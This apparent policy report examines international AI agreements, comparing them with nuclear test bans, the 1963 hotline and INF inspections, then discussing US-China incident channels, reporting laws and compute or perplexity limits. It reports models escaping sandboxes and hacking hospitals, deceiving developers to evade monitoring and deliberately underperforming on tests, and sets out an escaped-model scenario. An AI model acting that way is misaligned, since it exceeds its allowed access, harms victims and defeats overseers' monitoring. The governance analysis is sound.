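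The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It had no verification provisions, since each side could watch those places from outside. Underground testing stayed legal, partly because Kennedy wanted eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet soil and Khrushchev would accept only two or three. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could meet the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, and that the Geneva network would have exceeded it about tenfold if it had been built. The nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over three decades.

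In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a narrower agreement, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate did not consent to it until September 1990. The stated obstacle was the difficulty of measuring the size of Soviet tests. American officials described their seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Some told Congress that the Soviet Union could therefore test at 300 kilotons and appear to comply. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) argues that this was unlikely, because a 300-kiloton explosion has less than one chance in forty of measuring 150 or below, and a country planning to cheat could not know in advance which tests would measure low.

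Combining several measurements could also have improved the estimates, because independent errors partly cancel. If each of *n* independent methods is uncertain by a factor of *K*, the combined uncertainty is a factor of *K* to the power 1/√*n*. For example, three methods that are each uncertain by a factor of two have a combined uncertainty of about a factor of 1.5.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that the main obstacle to further limits was that several American administrations were unwilling to stop developing new weapons. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favoured a test ban. But they quote a former Pentagon official who said much the same in 1988. He explained that opponents of a ban welcomed long discussions of an on-site measuring method because the method was useless for policing a complete ban.

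That method used a cable in a hole beside the bomb, while the Soviet Union preferred seismic measurement. An agreement of December 1987 let each side use either, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. Each country then hosted the other's scientists at a nuclear explosion in the Joint Verification Experiment. A Federation of American Scientists chronology dates the American explosion to 17 August 1988 and the Soviet one to 14 September. In Nevada, the American cable measured 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit, while the Soviet seismic reading was 140, as planned. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* credits the comparison with making the treaty's verification protocol possible. The treaty entered into force in 1990, sixteen years after it was signed.

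Preparation for a complete test ban had meanwhile continued at a lower political level. The Conference on Disarmament's Group of Scientific Experts, which dates from 22 July 1976 (Conference on Disarmament, 1991), designed an international seismic network and tested it in stages. The third trial began full-scale operation on 1 January 1995 (Ringdal, 1996). When diplomats finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty the following year, they could base its seismic monitoring on a network that scientists were already running.

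That treaty is still not in force because it lacks ratification by nine of the 44 named states it requires, including the United States, Russia and China. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. The monitoring system runs anyway. The treaty's preparatory commission, the CTBTO (2025), counted 301 of 321 planned stations in place by June 2025, almost 29 years after the treaty opened for signature. The system has detected every test North Korea declared, according to a CTBTO (2026) factsheet. The commission has nearly 300 staff and about $130 million a year, but it cannot send inspectors to a suspected site until the treaty takes effect. The commission also credits the treaty with creating a strong norm against testing, since countries have tested on only ten occasions since 1996, compared with more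 than 2,000 tests in the five decades before. The end of the Cold War probably explains some of that decline.

### The hotline

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, a message between Moscow and Washington could take up to 12 hours, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone*. At one point Kennedy's advisers had to guess what Khrushchev intended from two contradictory letters.

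*Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) traces the idea of a direct link between Washington and Moscow to 1958. FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* shows that in 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis, both governments proposed better communications as part of their plans for general and complete disarmament. The communications proposals stalled along with those plans.

After the crisis, the United States proposed the link separately, on 12 December 1962. The Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963, and the two governments signed on 20 June. Their *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) called for a link "as soon as technically feasible". It opened on 30 August, ten weeks after the signing and ten months after the crisis. Engineers could build it that quickly because it needed only teletype machines, a cable circuit and a radio backup. The governments agreed to add satellite circuits in September 1971, but these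 were not ready until January 1978.

The link has a mixed record. Neither government used it in the weeks of rising tension before the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. During the war they exchanged twenty messages over it while they worked towards a ceasefire, and the United States explained the movements of its fleet. But the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, also used the link to warn of a clash and "a grave catastrophe", and President Johnson responded by moving the fleet closer to Syria.

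### Inspectors at missile bases

*On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), the official history of the American inspection agency, notes that the United States had proposed on-site inspection for more than 30 years. Few treaties had included it. An early exception was the Stockholm Document of September 1986, in which 35 countries agreed to let small foreign teams inspect their large military exercises, with no right of refusal. States carried out five such inspections in 1987, one of them American.

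The breakthrough came with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated about 2,700 ground-launched missiles. The United States presented a draft with a comprehensive verification scheme on 4 March 1987, and by July the Soviet Union had agreed in principle to data exchange and inspections, according to FAS. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December.

The American government then had to create an inspectorate. Reagan ordered it on 15 January 1988, and about 40 people started work in temporary offices in February. Inspections began on 1 July, less than seven months after the signing. Over the next 60 days the Americans carried out 114 inspections covering 129 sites, and Soviet teams carried out 31, according to FAS. Planners had expected to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

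Moscow's change of mind had been the hard part. The agency could then move fast because the job required no new science. Its inspectors counted missiles of known types at listed sites, and it recruited former military attachés, Russian linguists and officers who had served in missile units.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* records that the United States had concerns about Russian violations from at least 2013 and withdrew in 2019.

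### A treaty that tightens

Governments signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, before scientists had settled what was causing the hole over Antarctica. It required only a partial cut at first, but experts had to review the evidence at least every four years. A qualified majority of the parties could then tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change would bind all parties. Adding a new chemical required an amendment, which each state had to ratify for itself. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out the main chemicals by 2000 instead of halving them, and in 1992 they brought the date for richer countries forward to 1996.

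States therefore did not have to settle the final limits before they started. Ending an agreement seems harder to plan. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) surveyed the ozone treaties and several arms control and climate agreements and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty.

### How far preparation helped

Scientists from rival countries did useful work together long before their governments trusted each other. They did so in Geneva in 1958 and again in September 1987, when fourteen Americans and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions near the main Soviet test site. It helped that the questions were narrow and that both sides could take their own measurements. Politicians still used the uncertainties as arguments against a treaty.

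The Cuban missile crisis made leaders willing to sign agreements they had put off, but it did not make underground nuclear tests easier to detect. By August 1963 they had a hotline made from familiar equipment and a test ban that covered only the places they could already monitor. It left out underground tests, which they thought they could not verify. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think that a near-disaster with AI could likewise push rivals to cooperate quickly, though perhaps only if they can verify each other's compliance. If so, an agreement made in a crisis would probably cover little beyond what states could already verify.

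Having the technology ready was not enough either, because better instruments removed one objection to a test ban without making governments want one. Seismologists had met the American standard of 1963 by the end of that decade, but governments took almost 30 more years to finish a comprehensive treaty.

The hotline and the INF inspections are the best evidence for waiting, since in both cases governments set up the system after the politics had changed and had it working within months. Whether AI verification could be set up as quickly depends on the method. Baker and colleagues think that staff interviews and whistleblower protections would need relatively little preparation, which makes them similar to the INF inspections. They expect that states could evade monitoring devices in or beside the chips until researchers make substantial progress, which makes these devices more like seismology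 in 1958.

Amodo (2026) names Project Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment as models for AI verification in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo builds verification hardware and would benefit from such a programme, but Vela is a fair model of what steady public money can do for a neglected science. The joint experiment is a weaker model for AI verification at this stage, because it compared two methods the superpowers had already developed.

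### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In May 1991 an American and a Soviet officer signed a report on the destruction of the last of 654 Soviet SS-20 missiles. Nobody could sign such a report for an AI model, because a copy of its weights might survive on any storage drive. An AI agreement could verify that chips were destroyed, but it would have to limit software mostly by controlling where and how people can run it.

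The INF inspectors also worked at military sites, where only military secrets were at stake. AI chips do mostly civilian work, and one data centre may serve hospitals, banks and an army. An inspector who could see everything on its chips would see the customers' data and the developer's trade secrets, so Baker and colleagues look for methods that keep models, data and code confidential. Civilian use complicated even the control of nuclear explosions. Both superpowers had programmes for using them in work such as excavation, so the 1974 threshold treaty needed a companion treaty, which took until May 1976, to stop anyone from passing off a weapons test as engineering. The Montreal Protocol did restrict a civilian industry, but the manufacturers could develop and sell replacement chemicals, whereas AI developers have no comparable substitute for a more capable model.

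The largest difference is speed. Finke estimates that America leads China by around seven months and that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre takes around four. The first INF Treaty inspection came quickly by arms control standards, but the wait after signing would still have used up nearly all of that lead, and the ten years that seismology needed would have been far too long.

Seismologists' work also kept its value however late the treaty came, because a five-kiloton explosion shook the ground in 1996 just as it had in 1958. Devices for monitoring AI training are more likely to become outdated, because the compute needed to train a given model keeps falling. A hotline is much less likely to, since a government can use it to warn of an AI incident whatever kind of model caused it.

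## What would states need to tell each other, and what channels exist?

A government would want a rival to report AI incidents, share data on compute and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and warn of a coming leap in capability. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits. Their announcements did not mention capability warnings or compute.

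### Four kinds of information

The most urgent information to share is about an incident in progress. If an AI system is breaking into hospitals abroad, the defenders need to know within hours, ideally minutes, which flaws it is using and how to recognise it. The developer's security staff usually know most, and the owners of the hacked machines know some of what they don't. A government may know nothing until one of them calls. Sometimes even the developer doesn't know. Anthropic was unaware of its models' unintended internet access until it searched its records. A developer that does know may keep quiet because an admission invites lawsuits and a description of the flaw would help other attackers. The victim may also keep quiet, because reporting an intrusion shows the intruder what the victim can detect.

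Test results can take weeks to reach other governments, provided they arrive before the model's release. For an open-weight model, that deadline is absolute. Companies hold most of these results, and the few government bodies that run their own tests hold the rest. Foreign governments need them to decide what to repair or guard. But a transcript in which a model correctly explains how to make a pathogen spread more easily gives readers part of the instructions for doing so, and leaked test questions lose their value because developers can train on them.

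States can still share how they built a test, how experts scored it and whether a model passed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even these could run into legal trouble, because China's commerce and science ministries have proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported. The ministries say normal exchanges can continue, but a Chinese engineer might want legal advice before explaining a model's weaknesses to Americans.

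The United States and China need different things from each other. Anyone can download and test China's open-weight models, and the American testing body evaluated DeepSeek's in 2025 without asking Beijing. China cannot do the same with a model that an American company keeps to itself. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that Chinese officials first suspected the claims about Anthropic's Mythos were hype, then began to worry that American firms could build powerful cyber tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. China therefore has more to gain from shared test results, and the United States from an agreement about safeguards on open-weight models.

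Warning of a leap in capability would be most useful months ahead, but such early warning is the hardest to obtain. Only a few executives and researchers would know that a training run had gone unusually well, or that their models had begun to speed up research. A state that warned a rival would give it time to prepare, but would also reveal the size of the lead and might provoke theft or sabotage. The rival might not believe the warning, since companies have long promised breakthroughs to investors and a government might exaggerate to win concessions.

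Missile launch notices are a partial model for AI. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other at least 24 hours' notice of every strategic ballistic missile launch. They stated the date, launch area and impact area, but did not have to disclose the missile's design. A similar notice for AI could give the start date of a large training run and its approximate size in FLOP, though it would not warn of a leap in capability that came from a better algorithm.

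In normal times, states could exchange data on compute in quarterly reports. Chip makers, cloud companies and data-centre operators hold most of this data. Each government would want to know how many AI chips the other has and where they are, as a baseline for checking any limit. But a military planner could use the same information to choose bombing targets, and it would reveal how far behind a country is. Some Chinese companies would also be reluctant to declare chips that reached them in breach of American export controls. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that negotiators kept those controls out of the September talks. That probably made it easier to agree on a channel, but it postponed a dispute that any exchange of compute data would reopen.

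### How the US–China channel came about

American and Chinese officials held one formal round of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office. In May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. China announced it first. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the White House had not yet formally announced it, although Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews. Lee and Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, both thought Anthropic's limited release of Mythos had made the two governments take the subject more seriously.

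By July the US and China were planning AI talks for September, before a visit by Xi to Washington, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, mainly to discuss trade. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, and that the world's two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency", as ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported. The Chinese account in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) had one sentence on AI and did not mention the proposal.

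The White House published the outcomes of Xi's visit on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American fact sheet announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The State Council, China's cabinet, announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents". Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), the official Chinese list of eight outcomes, lists AI seventh.

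Most of these differences are small. Both governments wrote of a "next" exchange because the New York meeting counted as the first, as Chinese state radio's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026) confirms. The difference in what they call the technology could cause more trouble. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (SI), but the Chinese text kept the ordinary word for AI. In American official usage, SI now means AI in general, so the two sides probably have the same systems in mind. But most specialists use "superintelligence" for something far beyond today's models, and an official who took the word in that sense could conclude that no SI incident had ever happened.

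The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

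An interview Bessent gave a week after the summit suggests that the agreement was less complete than it had seemed. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that he still "plans to propose" a process for the two governments to notify each other when something goes wrong, and that he thought Beijing would accept it. The simplest explanation is that they had agreed to have a channel but not on how it would work. Bessent said the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents, and terrorists or criminals who use AI for cyber or biological attacks. He also thought Beijing had been alarmed when Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. An American company then held information that the Chinese government needed about the incident.

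Bessent was more definite in a speech on 10 November, saying that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary listed no such topics. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, has observed that China had yet to set out clear objectives in public, which left the United States to shape much of the agenda. As of 17 November, the governments had still announced no separate date for the exchange. Bessent expected the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen that week to advance the dialogue.

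CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, and Xinhua's list adds that their militaries will soon sign a memorandum on the subject. Neither government has explained how the military line and the AI channel would work together, though an attack by an escaped model might seem to fall under both.

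### What the agreement leaves open

In September neither the US nor China defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which events would qualify and what each side would tell the other. In mid-November EconoTimes reported that both points were still unclear, and that nobody had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

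A case from June shows why the definition is difficult. During internal training and testing, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, a rule based on loss of control would have required a warning, but a rule based on damage would not. A low threshold would fill the channel with minor reports until officials stopped reading them closely. With a high threshold, the first message either side received might concern a disaster already under way, and the people handling it would have had no practice. A sensible arrangement would set a low threshold for routine messages between technical staff and a higher one for urgent alerts to ministers.

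It is also unclear who would answer. Bessent and He are economic officials who came to AI through trade talks, while the people who could interpret a warning work in cyber agencies, AI testing bodies and the companies. An agreed contact may also decline to talk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that it had immediately asked for a secure call between the two defence ministers and that China had refused. A duty to at least confirm receipt of every message within a fixed time would partly guard against this, because staying silent would then mean breaking a promise.

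Bessent has said only that either side should be able to alert the other quickly, which a network engineer might take to mean within an hour and a lawyer within a week.

A government that receives a message needs to know that it came from the other government and that it is true. The origin is easier to prove. The two sides can exchange cryptographic keys in person and keep the equipment off the internet, much as the superpowers supplied coding tapes for the 1963 hotline. AI makes these precautions more important, since a model can now imitate an official's voice and an escaped model might have access to government email. It is harder to prove that the message is true, since a government that had ordered an attack might also blame a runaway model.

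EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. A telephone line without such criteria would still be better than none, but in a crisis the officials using it would have to improvise rules that their governments could have written calmly months earlier.

### Institutes and scientific panels

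Several other bodies share information about AI risks, though they were not designed for emergencies. National AI safety and security institutes formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, but not China. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They run tests together and compare methods, partly because small changes in how testers set up a model can change its score. The American and British institutes went further in late 2024 by jointly testing new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. This required close trust between the two allied governments and the companies' consent.

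The *International AI Safety Report* shares less sensitive information with more countries. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Over 30 countries, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel. The report summarises published research, so it can give officials in rival countries a common description of a risk. It cannot reveal findings that companies keep secret, and an annual report comes too late to help with an incident.

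The United Nations has set up a 40-member scientific panel of its own, which also reports yearly and has no mandate to cover military AI. The United States voted against appointing its members in February 2026. The panel published its first report in time for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought together all 193 UN member states in Geneva, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The meeting let countries be heard that have no frontier developers but may be harmed by other countries' models, though it would offer little practical help to an Australian official whose statistics service had been hacked.

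### Duties to report, and sharing among companies

Law comes closer to what an incident channel needs, because it sets deadlines. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Under a code of practice that several large American developers have signed, a developer should make a first report within two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as a model copying out its own weights. It has longer for most other harms.

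California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The statute defines four kinds of incident, three of which involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

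Under these laws, a company reports to an official in the same jurisdiction. California's office may pass a report on to the federal government, but the statute has no provision for sharing it with a foreign government. Fifteen days is a reasonable time to prepare a careful account of what went wrong, but too long for the report to help stop an attack.

Companies can move faster. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Rival companies have good reason to cooperate, since a trick that removes one model's safeguards often works on another's. But the Forum had no Chinese members at the time, and antitrust law and commercial secrecy limit what its members will tell each other. A company might readily share a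 new method of attack but conceal that its latest model had doubled the speed of its research.

### An escaped model, step by step

Suppose an unreleased model at a company in San Francisco is doing a hacking exercise in a sandbox on a Friday night. It finds a flaw in the sandbox, reaches the internet and starts collecting passwords that might help with its task. By Saturday it has entered the records system of a hospital in Chengdu and the scheduling software of the port of Hamburg, which happen to run the same faulty program. No one ordered this, and it hasn't hurt anyone so far. This scenario resembles the break-out by OpenAI's models in July.

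The company must first notice that the model has escaped. If its monitoring works, engineers can cut the model off from its chips within hours, but they will not know immediately whether it has left copies of itself or stolen passwords elsewhere. If the monitoring fails, the company may first hear about the escape from a victim.

If the engineers do notice, they will probably call the federal government for help, though Congress has passed no frontier AI law requiring them to. California law may not require a report either, since without an injury only the clause about deceiving the developer could apply, and lawyers could argue for days over whether escaping a sandbox counts as deception. The 24-hour rule would apply if patients were in imminent danger, but the company might not realise that one of the addresses in its logs belonged to a hospital.

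Under the EU's general cybersecurity rules, the port operator in Hamburg must give German authorities an early warning of a significant breach within 24 hours. The operator can describe an intrusion but cannot know that an AI system acted on its own. The AI company knows this but may not have to report it to the EU, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release. Those are the models most likely to be involved in an escape from testing.

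Chinese officials may learn of the intrusion before anyone else in government. Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report significant cyber incidents within one hour. If the hospital is covered and detects the breach, the authorities could learn within hours that a skilled intruder using American servers is inside its network, and nothing in the report would suggest an accident.

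Someone in Washington must decide whether to use the incident channel. The company and whichever cyber officials it called have the facts, but the Treasury negotiated the channel. The governments have published no threshold that would settle whether two intrusions are enough. Intelligence officials may object that a warning would reveal to Beijing what an unreleased American model can do, and the company's lawyers may want to remove any description of the flaw. These concerns are reasonable, but discussing them takes time, and communication is most likely to fail at this step.

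Suppose Washington sends the warning after twelve hours. It tells the Chinese officials that a company has lost control of a model and that nobody ordered the attack, and it lists the internet addresses the model has been using. The officials have to judge whether to believe this. Engineers in China can compare the addresses with their own records. If the list leads them to break-ins they had missed, the warning becomes more credible, since an attacker would rarely give away access it still had. Describing the faulty program is more delicate, because American hospitals may use it too, and a full description would show Chinese hackers how to get into them. Washington could immediately send a rule for blocking the attack, then give the details after American hospitals had repaired the program.

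A less official route might work faster. National computer emergency response teams and the security teams of cloud companies often exchange lists of hostile IP addresses, and an engineer in Chengdu could email the American company whose servers were sending the traffic. That might stop the intrusion before any diplomat had read about it, but it would not tell the Chinese leadership whether the United States had intended the intrusion.

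## What would an agreement limit, and when would the limits start and end?

An incident channel obliges governments to talk, but it doesn't slow AI development. To do that, governments would have to agree on something to limit. They could limit training compute, chips, how well a model predicts text, what it can do in tests, or the kinds of research people may do. Developers could find ways around any of these limits, and most would become less effective as the technology improved.

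### Training compute

Engineers can calculate the FLOP in a training run from the model's design. For most models, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. Engineers can also calculate the total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time, so a developer who lied about one figure would have to make the other match. Because a compute limit applies before training begins, developers can tell whether a model is forbidden without building it.

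The simplest way around the limit is to improve a model using computation that isn't counted. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points to several methods that often go uncounted, including distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, and generating artificial text to train on. A developer could also split a long training run into several short ones, each starting from the previous run's weights, unless the rule adds their computation together.

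A fixed limit also loosens every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years a cap of *C* FLOP allows a model that would have needed *C* × *gᵗ* FLOP at the start. Suppose *g* is six and the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP. After two years, the cap allows a model that would originally have needed 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and after a little more than two and a half years, one that would have needed 10²⁶.

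Governments could lower the cap to compensate, but it would soon be too low to enforce. To stay as strict as it was on the first day, a cap of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10²² after two years. Just over two leading chips, running at 40 per cent of their top speed, could do that much computation in a year, and no inspectorate could monitor every pair of chips in the world.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss some highly capable models, and that reliance on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. He wants rules to consider what a model can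 do and how much AI speeds up research, as well as the size of a single training run. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵, which it expects to affect it more than most developers because it believes it trains models more efficiently.

The disclosure is less informative about the strongest models. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), one participant points out that "most" doesn't rule out Mythos and Fable having used more.

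### Chips

An agreement could instead limit how many AI chips a country or company runs. This would restrict the small experiments in which researchers discover better algorithms, which a cap on the size of a single training run does not cover. It would also restrict chips used to answer patients' questions or check bank transfers, which makes it a broad and expensive limit. A state could evade it by hiding chips or connecting large numbers of ordinary graphics cards. The limit would have to count total computing speed, because each generation of chips is faster than the last. Even then, better algorithms would let developers do more with the same computing speed.

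A narrower rule would limit the share of a company's chips that it may use to make models more capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could move the chips back later and progress would then spike. The rule also depends on companies honestly labelling how they use their chips, because an experiment that makes a model cheaper for customers may also make the next model stronger.

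### How well a model predicts text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a different quantity, perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Developers would commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

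Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. At each step, the model gives a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The log-perplexity, which engineers also call the loss, is the average of −ln *p* over the whole text. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 2.08) / 2 = 1.39. Its perplexity is e to that power, which is 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time.

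overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. These differences look tiny, but the scale is logarithmic and every hundredth is an average over a great deal of text.

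Perplexity has a clear advantage over FLOP as a limit because it reflects efficiency gains in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. If a developer finds a more efficient method, the model reaches a lower loss, and therefore a lower perplexity, with the same compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone for this reason. Developers also monitor loss during pretraining, so they could stop a run before it crossed the limit.

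But pretraining is only the first stage. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and training rewards successful attempts. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a reply on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and released Anthropic's own loss curve, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The first is that loss does not reflect the second stage at all. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

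Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make the number worse without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give an absurd example. A model that never uses the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, though it may be highly capable in every other way. A developer could do something harder to spot, such as making a model treat one token in every hundred as a thousand times less likely than it should. That would add 0.01 × ln 1,000, or about 0.07, to the log-perplexity, so a model at 0.69, inside the range OpenAI expects to be transformative, would score 0.76. Auditors could read the training code and data, or briefly retrain the model to recover what the developer had hidden. But Larsen and colleagues admit that it may be unclear whether some changes, such as a new way of dividing text into tokens, count as cheating.

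The third drawback is that if an agreement limited only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the artificial settings in which models practise, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

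Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how quickly such a limit would become outdated. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and uses a linear regression to predict their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, from their log-perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent of the 13.3-point annual improvement in the best open-weight models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). If this holds elsewhere, a perplexity cap would at best roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it holds for the leading companies' closed models. Under a cap, those companies would also have a stronger reason to improve the second stage than anyone had during the period he studied.

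Halving the speed of AI progress is worthwhile, and Larsen and colleagues support the proposal as it stands. But they think today's pretrained models may already be good enough that further training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. Developers could then comply fully with a perplexity limit and still cross the threshold that most worries rival states.

### Tested ability and kinds of research

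A limit on tested ability tracks the danger most directly, and better algorithms would not loosen it. Besides loss, Kaplan would measure the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI accelerates AI research. But testers can only measure a model that has already been built, so by the time they find that it exceeds the limit, a spy can steal its weights. Developers could also train a model to do badly on the relevant tests. A capability limit therefore works better as a second check on models that have already met a compute limit.

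Better algorithms make a cap outdated, and limits on research would slow their discovery. Without such limits, according to Larsen and colleagues, a cap creates an overhang, a stock of discoveries that companies have made but are not allowed to use. A thief or a company that broke the rules could use these discoveries at once, and a company that waited could use them as soon as the rules ended.

Research is hard to measure because nobody can count ideas, and a forbidden project can look like ordinary product engineering. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes some proxies: how much of AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. A rule could cap the share of research that AI performs, but each company would have to decide how much of a discovery to credit to the model,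 and two companies could easily count differently. This measure would be useful in reports to regulators long before it was precise enough for a treaty.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

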